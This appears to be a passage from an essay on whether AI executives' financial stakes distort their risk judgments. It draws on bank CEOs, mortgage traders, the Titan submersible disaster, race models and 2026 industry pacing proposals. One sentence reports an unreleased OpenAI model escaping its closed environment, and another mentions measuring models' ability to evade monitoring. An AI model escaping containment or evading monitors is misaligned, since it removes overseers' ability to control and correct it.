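Disclosing a conflict of interest can even make advice worse. In 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some of the advisers earned more if the guess was high. They exaggerated more when the guessers knew this, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers who knew discounted the advice, but not enough, and did worse than those who didn't know.

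Those advisers were probably exaggerating on purpose, so the result applies better to a company's public claims than to its private beliefs. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein later found that when advisers could choose whether to have a conflict of interest, the prospect of disclosing it made them more likely to avoid it. An AI company could use this by letting safety staff take cash instead of shares and publishing their choices.

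Warning people about their own bias doesn't seem to help either. When Babcock and colleagues told negotiators about the bias, the negotiators expected it in their opponents but not in themselves. Asking people to write down the weaknesses of their own case worked far better. When both students in each of the other 23 pairs did this in the 1997 experiment, the average gap between the two sides' guesses was $4,676 instead of $21,783, and 4 percent of the pairs failed to settle instead of 35 percent. An AI company could copy this with little effort by requiring whoever proposes a release to write out the case against it. The experiment had fewer than 50 pairs, though, and students with a grade at stake may give up a favorable view more easily than founders with $20 billion.

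Another remedy is to get the estimate from people with no stake in the answer. In the shading example, the executive could trust them only partly and would still wait. If he averaged their 8 percent with his own 5 percent, he would get 6.5 percent, which is above the 5.1 percent he accepts.

An evaluator who owns no shares in a company may still not be independent of it. The auditors in the experiment had no shares in the companies they judged, but imagining that a company had hired them made them more lenient. A company that can choose, pay and dismiss its outside evaluators puts them in a similar position. A regulator or an industry fund could hire the evaluators instead.

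Students were less biased if they read the evidence before learning which side they were on. Kunda reports that people also judged more carefully if they knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their conclusions, but telling them afterwards made no difference. Evaluators should therefore decide before the first run which results would count as dangerous and how many times anyone may repeat a test.

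Outsiders usually know less about the model than the people who built it, and someone who has made a career of warning about AI may find it as hard to lower an estimate as a founder finds it to raise one. The students' guesses could be checked against a judge's award, but estimates of the probability of extinction can't be checked this way, so nobody can show that the outsiders' 8 percent is more accurate than the executive's 5 percent.

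An executive can also ignore an outside estimate he dislikes. That would be harder if the company had already promised publicly not to release a model when the estimate exceeded a stated level, because he would have to break that promise to release it. By contrast, he can lower his own estimate without asking anyone or leaving a trace.

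## Bankers and inventors who bore the losses they risked

Nobody can observe an executive privately lowering his estimate of a risk, but people reveal something about their beliefs when they stake their own money or lives on them. If the shared-downside argument is right, people should also be more careful the more they stand to lose. The 2008 financial crisis allows a test of this for money, because the heads of American banks owned large stakes in firms that lost enormous sums. There is much less evidence about people who risked their lives. The best-documented case is Stockton Rush, who died in 2023 in a submersible his own company built.

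### Bank chiefs who kept their shares

Economists have long thought that owning shares makes chief executives manage more carefully, because they lose money when the company does badly. After the financial crisis, many people argued that the way banks paid their executives had not made them care about long-term losses. If so, the banks whose chief executives had the most at stake should have done best in the crisis.

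Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, examined chief executives' financial stakes in 95 US lenders. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options worth more than eight times that year's pay. James Cayne of Bear Stearns had about $1.06 billion at stake, and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers had $911 million. The researchers calculated how much each chief executive would gain from a 1 percent rise in the bank's share price, which was about $500,000 for the median. They compared this figure with the bank's share returns from July 2007 to December 2008, allowing for its size, 2006 returns and how highly the market valued it.

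The banks whose chiefs had more at stake in dollars did worse. A stake one standard deviation larger, or nearly five times as large, went with returns 9.6 percentage points lower, which implies returns about 4.3 points lower for a stake twice as large. The result held when the researchers left out the investment banks, so it did not depend on Cayne and Fuld. The percentage of the bank that its chief owned had no clear relation to returns, and neither did options or cash bonuses once the researchers allowed for other differences. Among lenders that took deposits, those with more capital to absorb losses did better.

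The chief executives could have avoided the losses by selling their shares early, but more than three quarters of those whose trades Fahlenbrach and Stulz could follow reported no sales in 2007 and 2008. The researchers also looked for contracts that would have protected the executives against a fall in the share price and found none. The executives lost an average of $31.5 million on their shares, though the median loss was $5.1 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz concluded that the executives had taken risks they thought were good for shareholders and were surprised by the result.

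This does not prove that large stakes caused the losses. If a bank had gambled successfully for years, its share price would have been high by 2006, making its chief executive's stake larger, and controlling for one year's returns may not remove that effect. It is safer to conclude that having a fortune at risk did not make these executives noticeably more careful. Even if it had, they would have been protecting the interests of shareholders, who can gain from risks whose worst losses fall on the government's deposit insurance.

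### What the executives had already taken out

Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, objected that the executives' losses in 2008 had followed years of gains. They added up what the top five executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman had received from bonuses and share sales since 2000. The figures for the two chief executives show how much difference these earlier gains make.

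| Chief executive | Final shareholding at its 2007 peak | What he got for it | Bonuses and share sales, 2000–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayne, Bear Stearns | $963 million | $61 million | $377 million |
| Fuld, Lehman | $931 million | Almost nothing | $523 million |

Cayne's $377 million includes the $61 million he received when JPMorgan bought the failing bank. The five executives at Bear Stearns together started the period with holdings worth roughly $800 million and took out about $1.4 billion. The five at Lehman started with about $600 million and took out about $1 billion. Both groups made money over the whole period, while an investor who had held either bank's shares since 2000 lost most of the investment. Neither bank recovered any of the bonuses.

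Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives did not foresee the collapse, since they would otherwise have sold everything. Their point is that someone who sells some shares every year can gain from a policy that raises the price now and brings a risk of collapse later. Suppose a banker has shares worth $100 million and sells a tenth of them at the start of each year for ten years. A risky policy makes the shares worth 30 percent more but brings a 5 percent chance each year that they become worthless. His expected receipts are

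$13 million × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95⁹) = $104 million,

compared with $100 million under a safe policy. An investor with the same holding who waits the full ten years to sell expects only $130 million × 0.95¹⁰, or $78 million. The banker can prefer the risky policy without expecting the bank to fail in any particular year.

Bhagat and Bolton (2011) point out that governments in the United States and Europe regulated bankers' pay after the crisis on the assumption that it had encouraged excessive risk. Their study of 14 of the largest US financial institutions mostly supported Bebchuk and colleagues. But the two accounts are compatible, because the banks' chiefs could have had a reason to take too much risk and also failed to see how much they were taking. Bebchuk and colleagues concede that this failure might have led to the same decisions whatever the incentives.

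The reply does make the banks a weaker test of the shared-downside argument. Their executives had put hundreds of millions of dollars out of danger, but an AI executive cannot escape extinction by selling shares.

### Mortgage traders who bought houses

Bankers might also have known that the housing boom would end badly and carried on because their bonuses depended on it. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) looked for evidence of this in public records of bankers' own home purchases and sales. They took names from the attendance list of a 2006 conference on securitisation, the business of bundling loans and selling investors a share of the repayments. Most of these people were middle managers at banks, hedge funds and mortgage lenders whose work included judging what the bundles were worth.

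A trader's decisions about his own homes show what he believed about house prices more clearly than his trades at work do. He could earn a bonus by selling bad mortgage securities whether or not he believed in them, but nobody paid him to buy an overpriced house for himself. If he had expected prices to crash, he would have had good reason to sell his second home, or at least not to buy one.

The researchers compared the managers with analysts who followed large companies other than housebuilders, and with lawyers who did not specialise in property. Neither group had special knowledge of housing. The analysts were a particularly useful comparison because they worked for similar firms and probably received good bonuses in the same years. If the mortgage managers had bought houses only because they had money to spend, the analysts should have done much the same.

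From 2004 to 2006, the mortgage managers bought more second homes than the analysts and lawyers they were compared with, and more often moved into more expensive houses. The difference was larger in Southern California, where the boom was more extreme. House prices in Los Angeles rose more than 170 percent between 2000 and their peak in 2006, then fell more than 40 percent by the end of 2011. The managers' homes performed significantly worse as investments than those of the other two groups. During the crash, the managers were also quicker to sell houses bought in the boom, which suggests they had expected their high incomes to last.

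Cheng and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. The managers did not have subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit) themselves, so their houses are weak evidence of what they thought of those loans. They might have protected themselves in ways that property records don't show, such as betting against housebuilders' shares. Perhaps nobody could have recognised the bubble from the information available, however honestly they looked at it. In Tuck School of Business' *What the Bankers Knew*, Cheng says bankers may have known about problems with subprime securities without seeing the wider crash coming.

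The study is strong evidence against the idea that these managers saw a general crash coming and kept quiet to protect their bonuses. It does not rule out that money affected them, because years of profitable work in mortgages might have made them optimistic about housing. Equally, optimists might have been more likely to choose that work. Managers at the firms whose shares did worst in the crisis also did particularly badly with their own houses. Cheng suggests that groupthink may be the reason, but the same pattern would appear if those firms had hired optimists.

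AI researchers who believe their work is probably safe may be as sincere as the managers who bought houses, and could be just as wrong.

### A chief executive in his own submersible

OceanGate, the company Rush co-founded and ran, took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres down. Deep-diving submersibles usually have a spherical hull that holds at most three people. OceanGate's Titan had a cylindrical carbon-fibre hull that held five and was lighter, which made it cheaper to transport. On June 18, 2023, the Titan imploded on the way down, killing Rush, who was piloting, and four others.

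The US Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) describes years of warnings. In January 2018 OceanGate's director of marine operations, David Lochridge, inspected the first hull and listed 26 components that needed correction or further attention. The company fired him five days after he submitted his report and later sued him when he complained to a government agency. That spring, more than 20 people in the submersible industry signed a letter urging Rush to follow established safety practices. In May 2019 a pilot found a crack about four feet long in the hull. Rush wanted to grind it out and dive again within three weeks. OceanGate told customers it had cancelled that year's expedition because of problems with the support ship, and did not mention the crack.

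OceanGate eventually replaced the hull. It took the new one on only 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before using it to carry passengers to the Titanic. Rush relied on sensors that detected cracking sounds and measured how the hull changed shape under pressure. He often said the sensors would give ample warning of danger if the hull became noisy after a quiet period. An engineer who had worked with OceanGate told the investigators that the system was meant to help people decide, between dives, whether the hull was still fit to use, and was not designed to predict a sudden failure during a dive.

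There was still a warning a year before the disaster. The hull had gone quiet during the 2021 expedition, but it was much noisier in 2022. People on board heard a loud bang during a dive that July, and afterwards the hull also began to change shape differently under pressure. According to the Coast Guard, the increase in noise was obvious from the company's own dive log. Nobody at OceanGate acted on it. The company then left the Titan outdoors for most of the Canadian winter and did not accept a $1,750 quote for a cover. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) also criticised the company's engineering and its analysis of the sensor data.

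Money was part of the reason. OceanGate charged customers $250,000 each in 2022 and 2023 and spent their payments on running costs as soon as they arrived, so it could not easily cancel a dive and give refunds. By 2023 it was asking staff to go without pay temporarily. Rush advanced the company $1.85 million of his own money between June 2022 and May 2023. The Coast Guard found that the need to look fully operational to investors directly affected several decisions about the last expedition.

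Rush was OceanGate's chief pilot and, according to the Coast Guard, its primary investor, so he had his money and his life at stake. In December 2018 he took the first hull down to 3,939 metres alone. On a dive to the Titanic in July 2021, the mechanism for dropping the weights failed, and the mission director repeatedly told him to release the whole weight tray so the Titan could rise. There was no spare, and losing the tray might have disrupted later dives. Rush instead proposed waiting on the seabed for up to 24 hours, until seawater corroded the fastenings of the emergency weights. He gave up the idea after the people on board managed to drop some weights without losing the tray.

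This is hard to explain as a reasonable trade between money and the risk of death. The second hull made 28 dives after its shallow tests, and the last was fatal. A pilot who knew that each of those dives carried a 1-in-28 chance of death should make one only if he expected it to improve the rest of his life by at least 3.7 percent. Ten such dives would have to improve it by 44 percent. The real risk must have changed as the hull weakened, and a single disaster is a poor basis for estimating it. But nothing suggests that Rush thought he was making such a trade. The BBC's *Boss of Titan sub firm said* quotes him telling Lochridge in 2018 that he had "no desire to die" and thought the dive "one of the safest things I will ever do".

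Rush is about as close as a real person comes to the king who takes his own vaccine. He would die if he got the engineering wrong, and he had better access to the evidence than any passenger, but he still got it wrong. His willingness to dive may have made things worse, because passengers could easily take it as proof that the Titan was safe. The Republic's *Titan sub disaster tied to ignored warnings and weak oversight* reports the board's view that he might have faced criminal charges if he had survived, but the threat of prison could hardly have deterred him more than the risk of death did.

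The effect of wealth is less clear in his case. Lochridge gave a different motive in emails quoted by Fortune (2024), writing that he feared Rush would kill himself and others "in the quest to boost his ego". Rush had also spent more than a decade trying to open the deep ocean to the public, and giving up the Titan would have meant admitting failure. The money he put in near the end gave him more to lose if the company closed. That could have made bad news about the hull harder to accept, but so could concern for his reputation.

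### Inventors who harmed themselves

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of stopping the development of superintelligence, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their *Making Sense of the Death Race* cites several inventors and scientists to show that people often endanger themselves by mistake. Max Valier built a rocket-powered car, train and plane in the 1920s, and died in 1930 when an experimental engine exploded. Thomas Midgley developed the lead additive for petrol, insisted it was safe and gave himself lead poisoning.

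Valier and Midgley made different kinds of mistake. Anyone who works with experimental rocket engines knows that they can explode, so Valier may have understood the danger and accepted it for the sake of the work. Midgley denied a danger that had already made him ill, which is closer to what critics suspect of AI executives. Yudkowsky and Soares's other example of denial, the statistician Ronald Fisher, is weaker. Fisher smoked, disputed the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and died of colon cancer, which they say is 39 percent more common in long-term smokers. Even if smoking causes all of that difference, the chance that it caused Fisher's cancer is only 0.39/1.39, or about 28 percent.

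These cases can't show how often inventors behave like this. Writers remember Valier because his engine killed him, and hardly anyone records the name of an engineer who decided to test an engine from behind a wall. Similarly, the loss of the Titan led to a 300-page report, but no one writes such a report when an owner scraps a doubtful hull, so Rush might be as unusual as one founder in a hundred.

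Even so, a rare type of person matters when any one of the few companies building the technology could cause a disaster for everyone. If one founder in a hundred were like Rush, the chance that at least one of five companies had such a founder would be about 5 percent. It would be higher if people like him were more likely to start such companies or to stay in charge of them. Rush stayed in charge partly by dismissing those who disagreed with him.

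The banking studies avoid most of this problem because they cover whole groups of people instead of famous failures. But they cover only one crisis, and the executives and managers in them risked losses much smaller than death. If the executive who spends $40 million a year lost nine tenths of it, his utility with a gamma of 1 would fall from 12.9 to 10.6, and death would be 5.6 times as bad as that loss. With a gamma of 2, his utility would fall only from 6.999 to 6.99, and death would be nearly 800 times as bad. So bankers who were careless with their fortunes might have been much more careful about a risk of death.

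### When sharing the danger makes people careful

There is good evidence that people take fewer risks when they are more exposed to the consequences. In 2007 the economists Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit found that drivers in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, drove more recklessly as their cars became safer. Injuries still fell overall, because the extra recklessness cancelled only part of the benefit. The danger was much clearer to these drivers than the danger of extinction is to AI executives, because the drivers knew what a crash looked like.

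Accident rates in flying suggest that fear of death alone does not stop pilots from taking bad risks. Airline and private pilots both expect to die in a bad crash, but American private flying has about one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours, many times the airline rate. Airlines' better aircraft and more experienced crews account for part of the difference. Airlines also have a second pilot, compulsory checks and outside inspectors, so a pilot who badly wants to take off in poor weather cannot decide alone that it is safe.

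The people most comparable to Rush are others who run submersibles. Their pilots would also die if the hull failed, and the Coast Guard says that commercial submersibles had a strong safety record before the Titan, which it attributes partly to established procedures for deep-sea work. Other builders pressure-test a hull before anyone dives in it. Pilots of certified passenger submersibles in Hawaii and Guam must hold a licence and pass medical and drug tests. An explorer who had dived to nearly 11,000 metres told the investigators that a second submersible should ideally be at the site in case the first gets trapped. The least he would accept was a small robotic vehicle that could inspect the trapped submersible, but OceanGate had neither.

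One owner who piloted his own submersible recognised the danger while aboard the Titan with Rush, on a dive to 3,760 metres in April 2019. He heard sharp noises like gunshots from one part of the hull. He wrote to Rush that they probably came from a worsening defect, and asked what would make him stop diving. Rush replied that he planned up to five more dives to collect data. Less than six weeks later, the pilot's inspection revealed the crack. Both men had heard the noises and shared the danger, but only Rush had a company that depended on the hull.

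The industry's record reflects both its rules and the risk that divers themselves bear. People who dive for a living have a strong reason to want good rules, and their own exposure probably helped to create them. But some owners are less cautious than others, and outside checks protect passengers from those who aren't cautious enough. OceanGate avoided those checks by operating the Titan without certification.

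For a time, OceanGate also had an internal check. In the spring of 2019, the director of engineering refused to approve dives to the Titanic because the hull was flexing too much, which forced Rush to arrange more tests. The crack was discovered during those preparations, and Rush fired the director that July. The company had another engineering director during the 2021 and 2022 expeditions, and both went ahead, so having one did not guarantee safety. The second director left in early 2023, partly because he thought the company was compromising safety too much. Rush did not replace him before the final expedition, and the Coast Guard concluded that his absence removed someone who might have blocked it.

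## Competition over who builds first

If Rush had cancelled the Titan's last expedition, no rival would have taken his passengers to the wreck in a hull like his, and all five people aboard would have lived. The head of an AI company who expects a rival to build an equally dangerous system can't be as sure that holding back would save anyone. This is the third reply to the shared-downside argument, and it can apply to an executive who isn't unusually greedy or deceiving himself.

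### What holding back would save

Added risk is the difference one company's action makes to the total probability of ruin, given what its rivals would do anyway. Let p be the chance of ruin if the executive's company builds the system, r the chance that a rival builds one if his company doesn't, and q the chance that the rival's system causes ruin. Then

added risk = p − r × q.

If p and q are both 10 percent and r is 90 percent, the risk is 10 percent with building and 9 percent with holding back, so building adds only 1 percentage point.

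Suppose that building would double the consumption of the executive who spends $40 million a year. If no rival existed, he would refuse a 10 percent risk, since the most he accepts for a doubling is 5.1 percent with a gamma of 1 and 0.007 percent with a gamma of 2. With the rival, and a gamma of 1, building gives him an expected utility of

0.90 × 13.601 = 12.24,

and holding back gives him

0.91 × 12.908 = 11.75.

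So he builds. With a gamma of 2, however, he still holds back, because the figure for holding back is 6.37 and the figure for building is 6.30. He would build only if he were more than 99.9 percent sure that a rival would build.

Suppose he thinks his own company is a little more careful than its rivals, and puts p at 8 percent while q stays at 10. The added risk is then 8 − 9, or −1 percentage point. Building appears to make him safer, so he would build even if he owned no shares and expected no reward.

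| Executive | Gamma 1: builds if r is above | Gamma 2: builds if r is above |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks all companies equally dangerous | 52% | 99.9% |
| The same, but ten times richer | 59% | 99.99% |
| Thinks his own company's risk is 8%, not 10% | 31% | 80% |

Making him ten times richer hardly changes the decision, but lowering his estimate of his own company's risk by 2 points changes it a great deal. His beliefs about his rivals, and about how he compares with them, can therefore matter more than the size of his stake. These beliefs are also easy to bias, because he knows his own company's precautions in detail and hears about his rivals' mostly when they fail. The heads of five companies could each think their own is the safest for this reason, though at least four of them would be wrong.

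One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong post by StanislavKrym, defended Anthropic with much larger numbers. He wrote that stopping alone is a bad bet if things have an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly and only 60 percent when anyone else does. With r at 90 percent, the added risk is 20 − 36, or minus 16 points. The conclusion follows from the numbers, but he offered them as an illustration, and the result depends almost entirely on the 20-point gap between Anthropic and everyone else.

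### Whether a second system brings a second risk

The formula assumes that only one system matters. That would be right if the first superintelligence stopped anyone from building another, or if every company's system had the same flaw, so that one launch settled whether they were all deadly. Otherwise the rival may go ahead even after the executive has built his own system safely. With independent risks, the total chance of ruin if he builds is

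10 percent + 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 percent = 18.1 percent,

compared with 9 percent if he holds back. The added risk is then 9.1 points instead of 1, and even the executive with a gamma of 1 refuses.

An executive who says that somebody else would do it anyway is making a claim about technology as well as about competitors. The claim is weakest for survivable harms. If two companies each release a model that helps criminals attack hospitals, the criminals can choose between them, and a safeguard that stops them on one may be missing from the other.

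His own choice can also change r and q. A company that enters the race may frighten its rivals into hurrying, which raises both. Amodei claims the opposite effect for Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which careful practices spread because they attract staff and customers. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies soon take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but replies that Anthropic also pulls other companies into a race to superintelligence. Amodei concedes a tension, since leading the field gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds the field up. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

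### How each company's reasoning creates the danger

In the example, 9 of the 10 points of risk exist only because the executive expects someone else to build. His rivals may be making the same calculation about him. Grace's page for AI Impacts describes how, if many people choose independently and each expects the others to deploy enough dangerous AI to destroy humanity eventually, even those who would have refused as sole decision-makers have a reason to deploy it. Each can truthfully say he added very little to the risk. If they all held back, r and the risk would both be zero.

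Musk gave this kind of reason for his own decision in remarks from June 2025, quoted in *Making Sense of the Death Race*. He said he had been dragging his feet on AI and humanoid robots because he did not want to make the Terminator films come true. Once he thought their development was inevitable, he saw only one choice, to be "a spectator or a participant". In terms of the formula, he had come to believe that r was close to 1. If he also thought his own systems were about as dangerous as anyone else's, he would have seen almost no added risk in taking part, and any benefit would have persuaded him.

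He did not mention money, and he seems to have valued taking part for its own sake. He also gave this account after starting his AI company, so it could be a justification he found later. Yudkowsky and Soares, who quote him, suspect something similar of AI researchers who say that China will build the technology if they don't. They point out that people did not give this reason when OpenAI began. They add that someone who thought both outcomes were horrible would at least bring up a treaty. That is a useful test of sincerity, and several executives came closer to passing it in 2026.

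### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled how much safety competing teams would give up to win. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ (mu), and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but when μ is small, a team can win by taking fewer precautions.

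A team gets a utility of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the level of enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one of n teams lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises at a rate of 1/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost is a higher chance of disaster if it wins, which it would do anyway with probability 1/n. The two balance when

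s = μ / (e × n),

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. The table applies the model's formulas to a race with μ = 1, where dropping all precautions gains as much as the largest possible advantage in skill.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capabilities | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
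| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does. The race is safest when teams don't know how far along their rivals are, because a leader who knows a rival is just behind has to drop nearly all precautions to stay ahead. AI companies publish benchmark scores with every release, so they know a good deal about one another. Secrecy would be a poor remedy, though, because, as Armstrong and colleagues note, it can hinder the trust that agreements require.

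The model can also be used to estimate how much of the danger comes from money. For an executive who cares only about consumption, enmity is 1 minus the ratio of his utility if a rival wins to his utility if he wins, which is the formula for accepted risk. If losing leaves him with $40 million a year and winning doubles it, his enmity is 0.051 with a gamma of 1 and 0.00007 with a gamma of 2. When two teams with this enmity know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster is 5 percent or 0.007 percent, respectively, compared with 67 percent when enmity is 1. Extra wealth is therefore a fairly weak reason to endanger oneself in a race, much weaker than hating the rival or dreading what the rival would do with the technology.

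### The most optimistic company decides

Companies can also cause a disaster without any rivalry. When any member of a group can act alone, the action happens whenever the most optimistic member thinks it should, so it happens too often even if everyone means well. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose five companies independently judge whether a system is safe enough to launch. It isn't, but each has a 10 percent chance of thinking that it is. The chance that at least one launches is

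1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 percent.

If equity makes each company slightly more optimistic and raises its chance of mistakenly launching from 10 percent to 15, the chance that at least one of the five launches rises to 56 percent. A bias that would be hard to detect in any one executive therefore matters more when several can act alone. If a launch needed the agreement of three of the five, the chance would be below 1 percent without the bias and below 3 percent with it. These figures assume that the companies make their mistakes independently. Companies that read the same research and hire one another's staff may make the same mistakes, and then a vote would help much less.

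### A race that nobody wants to win

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence would be a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call an assurance problem. In a trust dilemma, a state that is confident its rival will hold back prefers to hold back too. They argue that both states would have this preference because the race could start a war or end in loss of control, and even a controlled system could give a few people enough power to destroy democracy at home. They therefore reject the common description of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced.

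In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that gives its rival a probability x of holding back should do the same when

10x > 2x + 1 × (1 − x),

which is true when x is above one ninth. It needs only 11 percent confidence in its rival. In a prisoner's dilemma, no amount of confidence would be enough.

Writing about slowing AI down, Grace argued that people who speak of an arms race assume the winner gets something worth having, and that this isn't true of a technology that kills whoever builds it first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

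Which description fits AI executives depends on how dangerous they think the system is. Suppose two executives each have a gamma of 1 and an even chance of winning if both race, and the loser keeps what he has. If they put the risk of ruin above 5.1 percent, each will hold back if he trusts the other to, so they have an assurance problem. Between 2.6 and 5.1 percent, each would prefer that both held back but will build whatever the other does, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Below 2.6 percent, both would rather race. If an executive talks himself down from 8 percent to 5, he will therefore build even if he trusts the other to hold back, and stopping him will take enforcement rather than a trustworthy promise.

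Katzke and Futerman accept that a state might still race out of fear. Suppose the United States thinks its own superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of escaping control, and that China has a 20 percent chance of building one if America doesn't. If American leaders regard Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, q is 100 percent, and the added risk of building is 10 − 20, or −10 percentage points. Amodei objects to a pause partly for this reason, since he writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first. The fear could affect his choice even if he thought their success less bad than extinction, and it would affect him in the same way if he owned no shares.

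The practical difficulty is checking whether the other side has kept its word. Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible for superintelligence because a project would need the largest data centres, which inspectors could tell apart from ordinary commercial ones. They acknowledge that training methods that need less computing power could make checking much harder.

### What shares add to the rivalry

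Equity makes rivalry more intense when investors expect the winner to take most of the market. Suppose the leading AI company will eventually be worth $4 trillion and the others almost nothing. A company with a 25 percent chance of leading is worth $1 trillion today. If a delay cuts that chance to 20 percent, the company's value falls to $800 billion, and a founder who owns 2 percent loses $4 billion. If several companies were likely to prosper, a short delay might cost little more than a few weeks' profit.

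The rivals' shareholders gain the $200 billion that the delaying company loses. An investor who owned the same fraction of every company would lose nothing and have no financial reason to care which of them led. Executives have a financial motive to beat one another because each one's fortune is in a single company. Paying them partly in shares of their competitors would weaken that motive, although they would still gain if the whole industry moved faster. Such pay might also encourage them to fix prices.

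Investors can add to the pressure by replacing an executive they consider too cautious. If he expects the board to replace him with someone who will release the model, that successor affects his calculation as a rival would, and r is close to 1 even if no other company exists. An ordinary employee is always in this position. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, an OpenAI researcher expects the company to carry on without them.

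The excuse is weaker for Anthropic's founders, because their votes and the trust's power over the board would make it hard for outside shareholders to remove them. But the company needs investors' money for computers, and investors can refuse to buy new shares if it falls behind. Staff whose wealth is in the company's shares can also leave for a faster rival. A founder with secure control therefore has more freedom to be careful than a hired chief executive, but his caution may lose the company its lead.

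### Where coordinated pacing stands

If every company delays equally, their relative positions don't change, so the founder in the example keeps his 25 percent chance of leading. A credible agreement to delay also lowers r. If r falls from 90 percent to 40 percent, the added risk of building rises from 1 percentage point to 6, and the executive with a gamma of 1 chooses not to build.

OpenAI first slowed down alone. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped from the closed environment where it was kept. In September, Altman told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

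*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published the same month, sets out a three-step plan. First, Anthropic would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, whatever other companies did. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei warned that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support, since competition law restricts agreements among rivals to hold back. The plan has a clear attraction for shareholders because, as he describes it, companies would gain time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

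*Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed the idea within hours. Altman said that the shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*). Trent is suspicious of the agreement because he thinks slowing frontier development would protect the leading companies from competition. He may be right about that effect, so an executive's support for pacing is weak evidence that money doesn't influence the executive's views. But a rule that enriches the leading companies can still reduce the danger, since the race is usually safer with fewer teams in the model.

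Agreeing on what to limit has been harder. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Developers would promise not to go below a given loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, Davidmanheim (2026) objected that companies' loss figures are not directly comparable. Anthropic's models divide words into more pieces, which makes each piece easier to predict, so they would look closer to the limit than OpenAI's.

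Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but thought loss inadequate by itself because it misses everything a model learns in the second stage of training, when developers reward it for solving problems. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, gives his example. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

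Kaplan also warned that companies could make their loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit might push them towards more second-stage training, which he thinks is more likely to produce misbehaviour. Larsen, Lifland and Westover agree that developers could cheat in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026). For instance, a company could build a highly capable model that never used the letter Z and so predicted ordinary text badly. They still think a limit on loss would be better than nothing. Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

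Another approach is to restrict the computing power that companies spend on improving their models. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, prefer a definition of restricted work that is too broad to one that is too narrow, because companies would have a reason to relabel that work. All these disputes are about the problem that Katzke and Futerman identified between states. A company will slow down in return for a rival's promise only if it can tell whether the rival is keeping it. Amodei hopes the embedded evaluators will provide that check.

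Anthropic has taken some steps without waiting for an agreement. On November 30, less than two weeks after the company went public, Amodei announced that it had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to initially require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

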